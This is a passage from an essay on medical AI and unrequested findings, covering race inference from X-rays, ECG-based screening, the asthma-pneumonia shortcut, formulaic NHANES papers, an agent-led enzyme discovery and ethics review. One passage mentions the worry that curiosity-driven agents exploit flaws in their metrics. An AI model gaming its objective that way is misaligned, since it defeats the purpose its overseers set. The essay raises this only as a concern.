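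| Suspected cue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Several traits together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

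None of these cues came close to explaining the models' performance. Training on a set in which the groups had equal rates of disease lowered the AUC to 0.75, which is still well above chance. The team acknowledged that some bone might have remained visible after they removed the brightest areas.

Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect on the models' ability to predict race. They could still do it from X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it. Blurring did reduce accuracy, with the AUC falling to between 0.64 and 0.72. The team found no single region or level of detail that held the information.

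### Explanations since 2022

Later researchers have looked more closely at how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work showing that a model can predict race from a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. They also cite evidence that technical settings, such as the direction from which staff take the X-ray, contribute heavily to such predictions.

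Gichoya and colleagues answered this kind of explanation by noting that all patients in two of their collections had their X-rays in the same places by the same processes, and that models trained on images from a single type of equipment could still predict race. But a hospital can use the same machines for everyone and still X-ray bedridden patients from a different direction. If illness or access to care differs between racial groups, the direction of the X-ray will carry some information about race.

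In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to compare large sets of chest X-rays and describe the differences in words. They concluded that models tell racial groups apart through differences in how the images were acquired, not through anatomy. But on 57 test comparisons where the team already knew the main difference, the agent's top answer was right about 47% of the time, so its account of race is better treated as a hypothesis.

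*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives firmer support for the same view, using heart ultrasound. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were weaker, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. No one has yet settled how much of the signal in X-rays comes from patients' bodies and how much from their care. The answer affects what is being inferred, because a model that relies on the direction an X-ray was taken from has partly learned how the hospital treats its patients.

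### When an electrocardiogram becomes a screening test

The researchers in the retinal and race experiments were looking for those traits, but a hospital could run a similar model on a test that a doctor ordered for another reason. The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is a likely candidate because it is quick and cheap, and emergency departments often record one before they know what is wrong with a patient.

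*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 doctors in the Stockholm region about AI that reads ECGs. Half were specialists, and their fields ranged from cardiology to paediatrics. All of them regularly saw the automatic interpretations from ordinary ECG software, but none had used an AI system that could also predict future or hidden disease. Their views of such systems were therefore expectations, given in interviews between February and April 2024, more than two years before the paper was published.

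The doctors saw benefits, including help for less experienced colleagues and faster attention to urgent cases, but they also worried about what to do with unexpected results. One imagined a 22-year-old whose ECG indicated a raised risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and asked how that person was supposed to live. The case was hypothetical, and nothing in the interviews suggests that an ECG can detect that risk. Another doctor argued that withholding a result would be unethical if treatment could prevent or delay the disease.

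Allgårdh and colleagues argue that if software uses a routine ECG to predict unrelated diseases, the visit may shift towards opportunistic screening without the patient having understood or agreed to it. This raises the question of whether patients have a right not to know, and it also changes what the doctor owes them. Kwee and colleagues quote an older argument that when a patient asks for help, the doctor need only do the best that current knowledge allows, but a doctor who starts screening should have conclusive evidence that it can change the course of the disease for a significant proportion of people.

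Twelve interviews can't show how widely doctors share these concerns. Eight participants joined through referrals from earlier ones, and Allgårdh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions suggested possible worries the doctors hadn't raised themselves. The argument about screening, however, follows from adding predictions to a test that hospitals give to many people for loosely defined reasons, so it doesn't depend on how many doctors made it.

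### How far the comparison with BRCA testing goes

One of the Stockholm doctors compared AI-read ECGs with testing for variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The comparison works in one respect, since a BRCA result can justify serious decisions about monitoring or preventive surgery even though it gives a probability rather than a diagnosis. So uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep a forecast from a patient.

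Allgårdh and colleagues contrast BRCA tests with ECGs. People usually have a BRCA test to learn their risk, so a clinic can arrange counselling and consent around that purpose, but a patient having an ECG may only want to know why they fainted.

The results also differ in how they can be checked. A BRCA result combines a latent fact, that the patient carries the variant, with a forecast based on that fact. A laboratory can confirm the variant by sequencing the gene again, and researchers can study cancer rates among people who carry it. An ECG model's risk score may be a forecast that is not based on any such fact. A second model might give the same patient a different score, and repeating the ECG would show only whether the first model was consistent.

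Close relatives of a patient with a BRCA variant also have a clear reason to consider testing, because a parent with the variant has a one-in-two chance of passing it to each child. Relatives of a patient with a raised ECG score have no comparable test to take, unless the score leads to the diagnosis of an inherited condition.

The contrast is weaker when a laboratory finds a BRCA variant while sequencing a patient's whole genome for another reason, because that patient may be no better prepared than the one having an ECG. Fischer and colleagues observe that patients and doctors find it hard to plan for everything a genome might reveal, and that practice remained inconsistent even in Germany, where the law sets standards for genetic counselling. Genetics can offer medical AI some useful distinctions, but it hasn't solved the problem of unrequested results.

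Allgårdh and colleagues suggest that the duty to tell a patient should depend on how well researchers have validated the finding, how serious it is and whether anyone can act on it. A BRCA variant is well validated, serious and actionable. A new ECG forecast might predict a serious condition but be poorly validated, and the doctor would then have to decide whether an unreliable warning is better than none.

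### Traits that a model encodes but never reports

A model may also encode a trait that it never outputs. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases on 34,400 chest X-rays without giving it the patients' race. They then froze the network's parameters and trained a small add-on to predict race from its internal values. The add-on had an AUC of 0.64 on images from the same source and 0.62 on images from another. The network had therefore encoded some information about race, but much less than the models that Gichoya and colleagues had trained to detect it.

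"Finding" is too strong a word for this. The X-ray contains the same information, and we wouldn't call an unread X-ray in an archive a finding about the patient's race. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier research in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. The information may simply pass through a network that doesn't need it for its task.

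A patient's trait could change a model's diagnosis even if it is left out of the report. Gichoya and colleagues believed that models appeared to use race this way, although their experiments did not measure any new differences in diagnostic accuracy. Sutariya and Petersen note that such differences between racial groups tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

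Their own results also suggest that a model can encode race without using it for diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the add-on's AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.57 on the outside images. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079. If encoded race had been the main cause of that difference, removing some of it should have made the difference smaller. The test isn't decisive, because the masking also made the diagnoses less accurate overall.

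It makes more sense to count an encoded trait as a finding only once someone extracts it, and to treat any hidden influence on a diagnosis as a possible diagnostic error. Both can harm the patient, but they need different remedies. An extracted trait raises questions about who may know it, while a distorted diagnosis calls for comparing the model's errors across groups.

Foundation models make extraction easier because developers design their internal summaries for reuse. Earlier research that Sutariya and Petersen cite found that differences between racial groups were also more pronounced inside a foundation model than inside a single-disease model. A hospital might store a foundation model's summary of the stone scan to save computing time. Anyone with access to that summary and enough labelled examples could later train an add-on to estimate whether the patient smoked, without opening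 the scan or contacting the patient.

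## When an unsought pattern counts as knowledge or as research

A hospital that kept its summaries of thousands of stone scans could search them for general patterns as well as facts about one patient. Suppose the software reports, though nobody asked about spines or hearts, that people with a certain texture in the lower spine are more likely to develop heart failure within five years. Although a second scan can help identify a spot on one patient's liver, following up a single patient cannot settle a claim about people in general.

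### What a pattern has to survive

At first, the hospital knows only that two things occurred together in its own records. How much more evidence it needs depends on what it wants to claim.

| Claim | What could make it wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The texture and heart failure went together in these records | A mistake in the data or the code | Running the analysis again |
| The texture predicts heart failure in other patients | Chance, or something peculiar to this hospital | The same test on another hospital's patients |
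| The texture reflects something in the body that leads to heart failure | A shortcut or confounding | Comparisons between patients of the same age, on the same scanner |
| Treating the spine would protect the heart | The texture may be a harmless by-product | A randomised trial, or a well-tested biological explanation |

*Replication* means repeating a test on data that played no part in suggesting the pattern. Using held-out data from the same hospital gives some protection against chance, but those patients had the same scanners and doctors. Records from another country provide a harder test, which is why the Danish results for Delphi-2M were useful.

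A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The hospital might have sent its sickest patients to an older scanner that makes bone look grainy. Software that had learned to recognize the scanner would do well there and badly elsewhere, so replication could expose it. *Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome, as age affects both bones and hearts. It is harder to rule out because the pattern will turn up in every hospital that has old patients.

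Some uses of a pattern don't require it to cause the disease. If the texture reliably predicts heart failure, the hospital could offer heart checks to people with the texture, even if it does no harm. Treating the spine to prevent heart failure would require much more, including evidence that the texture helps cause it. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that findings made with AI still depend on good experimental design and understanding of causes, since most AI systems work from correlations alone.

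### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. The project also tried a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

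The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, records that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

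Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 5% die if they go to intensive care, but 20% would die if they went home. The records contain almost nobody with asthma who went home, so a model trained on them learns

p(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%

while the doctor deciding whether to admit the patient needs

p(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%.

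A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would quadruple the death rate of the asthma patients, because they would lose the care that had made their predictions accurate. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the predictions would have been right.

Intensive care was a step between asthma and survival rather than a cause of both, so this isn't confounding in the usual sense. Under the hospitals' existing practices, having asthma may really have improved a pneumonia patient's chances, but that was no reason to change those practices.

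The pattern could therefore have passed a replication test in any hospital that treated asthma the same way. A trial could not be run because, as Caruana (2017) pointed out in a talk, nobody could ethically collect the correct data. He added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The doctors exposed the danger by explaining the pattern, which they could do because they could read the rule. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. They still rejected the networks for use on patients because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. They thought pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment and would then also look safe to send home.

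Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of readable model, which has a separate risk curve for each characteristic and a few more for pairs of characteristics. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The team suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw a misleading curve.

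Inspecting a model this way works well with 46 characteristics. The same paper applies the method to hospital readmissions, where the model had 4,456 terms, but examines only the six most important terms for each of three patients. People can find a bad pattern in a readable model if they look at it, but nobody looks at thousands of patterns. A network trained to predict any event in a health record doesn't allow even that kind of inspection.

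### Mass-produced associations from a health survey

The asthma rule described a real pattern, but a search through enough data will also turn up associations that are due to chance. The publicly available National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests on around 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. Its latest round has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 possible pairs. If no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would still meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

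Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that linked a single NHANES variable to a single health condition. They found 341 from the previous decade, in 147 journals. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Other research on health databases also grew, but far more slowly.

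Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different association or a new analysis of an old one. None had corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association, means less when it is the best of many. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 papers as one large study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

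adjusted p = p × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ÷ rank

The sum in brackets is about 3.93. The link between muscle mass and depression had a p-value of 0.008, tied with another for 14th and 15th place. Ties take the later place in this procedure, so the adjusted value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059, just over the threshold. The p-value for vitamin D rose from 0.032 to 0.153. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

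The other 15 associations may still be real. The procedure is deliberately strict, and Suchak and colleagues concede that choosing the number of hypotheses to count is contentious. But the 28 counts only published associations. If the teams tested many others and dropped them, the correction was too lenient, and readers can't tell how many there were.

The choice of data raises similar doubts. Fourteen of the papers studied an index of inflammation calculated from blood counts, and only four used all the available years. One linked the index to kidney stones using data from 2007 to 2018, although the survey had figures up to 2020. Two others linked it to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but a researcher who can pick the years after seeing the data can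 often find a set that gives the desired answer.

A later paper, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, lists 411 NHANES papers that tested the same pair of variables as another paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, a 17-fold increase, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Three pairs had six papers each. Six analyses of the same survey are not independent replications, because they share any chance patterns in its data.

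It is uncertain how much of this AI did. Suchak and colleagues inferred its role from the timing, the repetitive format and the software that feeds NHANES data straight into analysis programs. They suspect paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Somebody could have produced many of the papers with ordinary statistical software. The method matters more than AI's share of the work. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how people can build a matrix of variables without a hypothesis and correlate them until something is significant. An agent told to find something interesting in a health database could do the same thing overnight. Byrne and Stender mention reports that such manuscripts were already overwhelming some journals (*More science friction for less science fiction*, 2025).

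### An enzyme system that 950 agents found

A loosely defined search can also produce a valuable finding. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the work as part of a programme to search DNA datasets for uncharacterised protein families. Anthropic's scientists were looking for something new but had not asked about this system, so it is a borderline case of an unsought finding.

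The search used about 950 agents and lasted 21 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that compares Anthropic's announcement with its technical report, reports that Anthropic's scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system did for the virus. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who read the report, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved more work.

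Anyone with the same databases can check whether the genes and repeats are there, so the pattern itself is well supported. It resembles CRISPR in its layout, but any medical use depends on what the enzyme does, which only laboratory experiments can establish.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, disputed that the discovery was new. His team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not published its results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the researchers had shared their work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists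 had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, but no public evidence settles the dispute.

This dispute gives some support to the pattern being real, because a team that spent four years on the same enzymes also noticed the repeats. It matters more for judging what the agents can do by themselves. In its announcement, Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the finding "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying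 but thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call the discovery. According to Anthropic, the agents flagged the odd arrangement of DNA unaided, and people then helped work out why it was interesting. That second step is a large part of science. If people also chose this result from many duller or mistaken ones, one success is weak evidence of how often the agents are right.

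Shen and colleagues tested their X-ray agent on differences they already knew, and it was right about 47% of the time. That is quite good for a tool that suggests hypotheses, since a team that tested ten suggestions might find four or five correct, but it would be a poor basis for changing anyone's treatment. The rate may be lower for differences nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones such an agent is meant to find.

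### Curiosity and surprise as training objectives

Some researchers want agents that routinely look for the unexpected. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and Champion propose turning curiosity, surprise, interest and other motives of human scientists into quantities that a machine can maximise. Partial versions exist in game-playing programs, which developers have rewarded for taking actions whose consequences the programs predict badly. This reward pushes the programs to explore, and programs trained this way have learned to play many games without using the score.

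For surprise, there are two common measures. *Shannon surprisal* is −log p(observation), the same quantity as the cross-entropy penalty for a single event. A model that predicts health records is trained to keep it low on average, whereas an agent that sought surprise would go looking for records where it was high. Many of these would be typing errors. *Bayesian surprise* avoids some of that trouble by measuring how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

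surprise = Σ p(belief after) × log [p(belief after) ÷ p(belief before)]

The sum is over the competing hypotheses. A typing error that the agent recognises as one doesn't change its confidence in any of them, so it scores zero. If an agent goes from 50% to 90% confidence that the spine texture predicts heart failure, the score is 0.37.

The asthma rule would score far higher. An agent that shared the doctors' view of asthma might start out only 5% confident that asthma patients die less often from pneumonia. If the records raised its confidence to 95%, the score would be 2.65, about seven times as high. The measure gives high scores to evidence that overturns medical opinion, and doctors' own precautions can make the data contradict that opinion. The formula does not distinguish a new fact about disease from a pattern produced by treatment.

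Krenn and Champion say that neither measure captures what scientists mean by surprise, and they worry about agents that exploit flaws in a metric. One precedent they discuss is Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes by maximising both Bayesian surprise and the predicted pleasantness of the dish. Medicine would need a substitute for pleasantness, and whoever chose it would face the same difficulty as the developers who used cost as a proxy for need. Krenn's group also still can't explain what makes a research idea interesting, despite collecting more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas from senior scientists.

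Physicists can sometimes do without an explanation. Krenn's programs have designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of study, the team did not understand why the designs worked, but it could confirm the calculations with separate software. Medicine has no such software for the human body. A doctor who can't explain a pattern has to rely on a trial, and for patterns like the asthma rule a trial would be unethical.

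### Whether machine learning can find anything really new

Philosophers disagree about how new these findings can be. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion answers two sceptics, Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge. Ratti ranked novelty in molecular biology by how much of the existing theory it disturbs. A result might add a model to a known family, force a change to the family, or change the concepts biologists use to describe what they study. Ratti argued that machine learning achieves only the first of these in practice, because people label the training examples with concepts they already have and use existing theory to decide whether to believe unexpected outputs. Boge allowed that deep learning might prompt a radical change of concepts, but thought that where there was little theory to go on, somebody would need the right ideas to make sense of the output.

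Champion replies that a familiar label doesn't mean people understand the thing it names. For example, researchers trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur, using ordinary records of which places had them. Its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then identified three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions, which was a new insight from old labels. The retinal photographs fit this argument well, because "male" and "female" were familiar categories but eye specialists had not known that a photograph of the retina could distinguish them.

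Champion also thinks changes of concept are too narrow a test of strong novelty. A result can be strongly novel if it reverses a belief about what is useful, greatly reduces uncertainty about where to look, or makes people aware of a true claim they had never considered. An agent searching medical data could plausibly produce any of these results.

I find no real conflict between this and the more practical half of Ratti's argument.

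This is persuasive about what machine learning can suggest, but it does little to weaken Ratti's point about checking. The doctors in the pneumonia project used existing medical knowledge to correctly reject the obvious reading of the asthma rule. The same habit could lead doctors to dismiss a true pattern that contradicts what they know. Being new doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, and making people aware of a true claim counts as progress only if the claim has passed some test.

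### The argument that ethics review may never begin

Somebody has to decide to carry out those tests, and in medicine that decision often brings in an ethics committee. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. When such research involves human subjects and the rules cover it, a review board must approve it unless an exemption applies. Critics of wide objectives can build an argument on the word "designed":

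1. The duty to seek review depends on whether an activity is designed to produce general knowledge.
2. A hospital can run software purely to care for its patients, without any such design.
3. That software can produce general knowledge anyway.
4. So general knowledge can come out of patients' data without anyone having had to ask a review board.

The premise about design is a fair reading of the definition. Intention has been a workable test because people rarely arrive at general medical knowledge by accident. A doctor who notices something odd in three patients has a suspicion and has to plan a study to test it.

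A hospital could also plausibly use the software only for care, since a hospital that runs an abnormality detector on stone scans wants to help the patients being scanned. But many broad objectives aren't meant to help particular patients. Someone who tells an agent to find something interesting in a patient database is seeking general knowledge rather than providing care, even if the request is vague. Anthropic's search for enzymes was research from the start, although it used viral DNA and had no patients to protect. The line between care and research is harder to draw when an agent changes direction. A doctor might ask an agent to explain a patient's flank pain, and it might compare the patient with 50,000 others and report a new risk factor for stones. The doctor didn't design a study, and it is unclear whether the agent's plan should count as a study design.

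The weakest premise is that care software can produce general knowledge. The software produces a pattern, and turning a pattern into knowledge takes mostly systematic, deliberate work. Once the hospital sets out to test its spine-texture pattern on another hospital's patients in order to share the result publicly, it has designed an investigation, and the definition of research applies. The gap is therefore smaller than the argument implies.

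The last case is a pattern that people act on without testing. Suppose the software finds that stone patients with a certain blood result rarely come back, and the hospital starts sending them home early. It doesn't plan to publish and calls the change a service improvement. Thousands of patients now receive different care because of a general claim that nobody has tested, and the blood result may have looked safe only because doctors used to watch those patients closely. Epic's Curiosity could have a similar effect one patient at a time, since each forecast applies patterns from millions of records, and no one has to write those patterns down.

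Even an ethics review might miss the error. Ethics boards mainly protect the people whose bodies or data a study uses, and they aren't set up to audit a model's thousands of associations. Review would have done little about the NHANES papers, whose data were already public and whose main fault was bad statistics. In the account by Caruana and colleagues, the researchers themselves decided that the neural networks were too risky for a trial. Separate rules govern permission to use the data.

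### Hospitals that learn from everyone they treat

The definition is harder to apply to a *learning health system*, in which a hospital continually studies the records of its ordinary patients, changes its practice in response, and studies the results. Supporters see this as a duty to patients, who otherwise receive treatments that nobody has properly compared. They have a point, since a hospital that never studied its records would not have learned that its care for pneumonia patients with asthma was working.

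Such a hospital designs all its care to produce knowledge. If all of that care counts as research, a review board would have to consider every change to a reminder or a prescription form, which would overwhelm the board and delay useful changes. If none of it counts as research because the hospital only wants to improve its own service, the hospital can change treatment based on an untested pattern without review. In both cases, whether a change is reviewed doesn't depend on how much risk it poses to patients.

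A better trigger for review would be how someone uses a pattern. Software could flag the spine texture without any review. Offering an extra heart check because of it might need a clinician's approval and a record of the results. Withdrawing intensive care from a group of patients would need independent review beforehand, whether or not the hospital hoped to publish. This approach would have caught the asthma rule, which could have killed people if a hospital had used it to decide admissions. It would not stop someone from publishing a false association, so journals would still need their own checks, such as the *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*.

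Regulators have begun to acknowledge the uncertainty. In September 2026 a British commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare published its recommendations. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research in England, had told the commission that people needed more clarity about when activities involving AI count as research and which rules then apply. Responding to the report, the HRA (2026) promised clearer guidance as part of a two-year plan, and its chief executive, Matt Westmore, spoke of "increasingly blurred boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care". British rules differ from the American definition, and the statement cites no project that escaped review. But it does show that the HRA, which is responsible for explaining the boundary, thinks developers and hospitals can't reliably tell where it lies. A hospital that can't tell whether what its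 software does counts as research is unlikely to ask for a review.

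## Why oversight needs a stated question

A hospital that does send a finding for review still has to give the reviewer something to check it against, which is harder for an "abnormal texture in the lower spine" than for a stone. The argument against wide objectives turns this difficulty into a general claim:

1. To oversee an output, someone must have a way to tell whether it is right.
2. That requires a defined condition, a defined population and a threshold for raising the alarm.
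3. A wide objective leaves these undefined.
4. So nobody can oversee the outputs of a wide objective in the usual way.

Aortic aneurysms illustrate the second premise. Doctors commonly define one in the abdomen as an aorta at least 3 cm wide. A hospital must also specify the population, because a 70-year-old man who smokes is far more likely to have an aneurysm than a 30-year-old woman, and the threshold, which is the score at which the software alerts someone. It can then collect scans and count the misses and false alarms.

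### Objections to the premises

Wu (2026) states the first premise in practical terms in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, saying that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. But a hospital can also monitor results without checking each output. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, summarises an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read, which uses a foundation model to draft whole reports. Across more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for X-rays when clinicians worked from the drafts. The evaluators could count errors even though the drafts were open-ended.

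The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that someone must be able to check every output. But monitoring still needs its own question. The evaluators had to decide which discrepancies were clinically significant, and Yesil points out that fewer report errors don't guarantee better patient outcomes. An overall improvement can also hide a type of finding that the software usually gets wrong. If the software became much better at lungs and slightly worse at adrenal glands, the total number of errors would fall and nobody would have a reason to check its adrenal findings.

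An expert can often judge a finding once it has been reported, which counts against the second premise. A radiologist who sees the spot on the liver may recognise a harmless cyst at once, without having defined "cyst" beforehand. Experts can grade whole reports this way too. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters found 70.5% of AI reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

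This is a good objection where the finding is visible, but a latent inference gives the expert nothing to look at. Experts who judge findings after the fact also learn little about what the software misses. A radiologist who confirms ten liver lesions learns only that those ten alarms were right. To learn how many lesions the software overlooked, someone has to search the scans on which it reported nothing, and they have to know what to look for. So the second premise is weak for direct oversight of things people can see, but much stronger for indirect oversight, which relies on error rates.

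Developers can answer the third premise by supplying the definitions later. Once the software has reported a few aneurysms, the hospital can define the condition, gather more scans and measure the errors, and a regulator could authorise findings in stages as the evidence arrives. This works for common conditions, but 10,000 scans would contain only about ten cases of a condition that affects one patient in a thousand. If the software caught nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Each definition added this way also narrows the objective, but only after the system is already in use.

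Stating a question has its own drawback, because people who are looking for one thing overlook others. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 24 radiologists to find lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last CT scan. About 83% of the radiologists missed the gorilla. Software with no fixed target might have drawn their attention to it. That is a reason to let software look widely, but radiologists can't infer from it how often an alert will be right.

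### A hundred checks on one scan

Suppose the hospital gives up on "report anything abnormal" and runs 100 checks on every stone scan, each for a named condition with known error rates. This is a favourable case for the software, since nobody could do the following sums for a truly open objective. If the checks err independently, the chance that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm is

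1 − specificity¹⁰⁰

At 99% specificity this comes to 63%. At 99.9% it is about 10%.

Most of the alarms would be false as well. If a condition affects 0.1% of patients and a check for it has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, then among 10,000 patients, 10 have the condition and the check flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 who don't have it, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is true.

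To convert this into working time, we further assume that all 100 conditions are equally rare, every check has 90% sensitivity, and a radiologist spends two minutes on each alarm.

| For 10,000 scans | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 47% |
| Review time | 363 hours | 63 hours |

At the lower specificity, one radiologist would spend about nine 40-hour weeks on the alarms, and the checks would still miss 100 cases. The hours don't include further scans or biopsies.

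*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot in which three radiologists wrote reports either from a standard template or from simulated AI drafts, half of which contained planted errors. They averaged 573 seconds per report with the template and 435 with the drafts. Over 10,000 reports, that difference would save 383 hours, but checking the alarms at 99% specificity would take nearly as long.

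The estimate of two minutes per alarm is a guess, and the total time depends heavily on it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no AI prompts and 34 seconds over those with four or more. At roughly two seconds a prompt, the 10,890 alarms would take only six hours. But those prompts all concerned breast cancer, which the readers looked for every day. A radiologist dealing with 100 conditions, some unfamiliar, would need longer, and an alarm that sends someone to look up earlier scans could take far more than two minutes.

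In practice, the checks' errors would be correlated, because many checks would share one foundation model and a patient who moves in the scanner can blur every organ at once. Correlation leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer patients. If the checks fell into ten groups of ten, and all the checks in a group always erred together, about 10% of healthy patients would get a false alarm at 99% specificity, compared with 63% if all the checks erred independently. Most of those patients would get ten false alarms. If all 100 checks erred together, 1% of healthy patients would get 100 false alarms each. The review might be quicker, since a radiologist who notices that the image is blurred can dismiss the whole batch.

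The radiologist and the software will together miss more tumours if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the software misses 10% of tumours and the radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 2%. If the radiologist also misses every tumour that the software misses, because those are the faint ones, both will miss 10%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement on average, but background information about the patient did help. The radiologists tended to treat the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they were reading.

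### The incidentalome

An early form of this argument comes from genetics. Radiologists already used the word "incidentaloma" for a mass that turns up on a scan done for another reason. In *The Incidentalome* (2006), Kohane, Masys and Altman adapted the word for the unexpected results they foresaw from tests that cover much of the genome. They feared doctors would be overwhelmed by the results, patients would undergo needless follow-up, and costs would rise with little benefit to anyone except the testing industry.

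In families where one person in 1,000 has a disease, a test with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity gives about one false positive for every true one. In a general population where one person in 100,000 has the disease, the same test gives about 100 false positives for every true one.

Kohane and colleagues then simulated a panel of up to 10,000 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. With the full panel, more than 60% of people received at least one false result. This is close to the 63% for 100 checks on a stone scan because a healthy person gets one false alarm on average in both cases. They acknowledged that real genomic tests are not all independent, but added that real tests are less accurate than the simulated ones.

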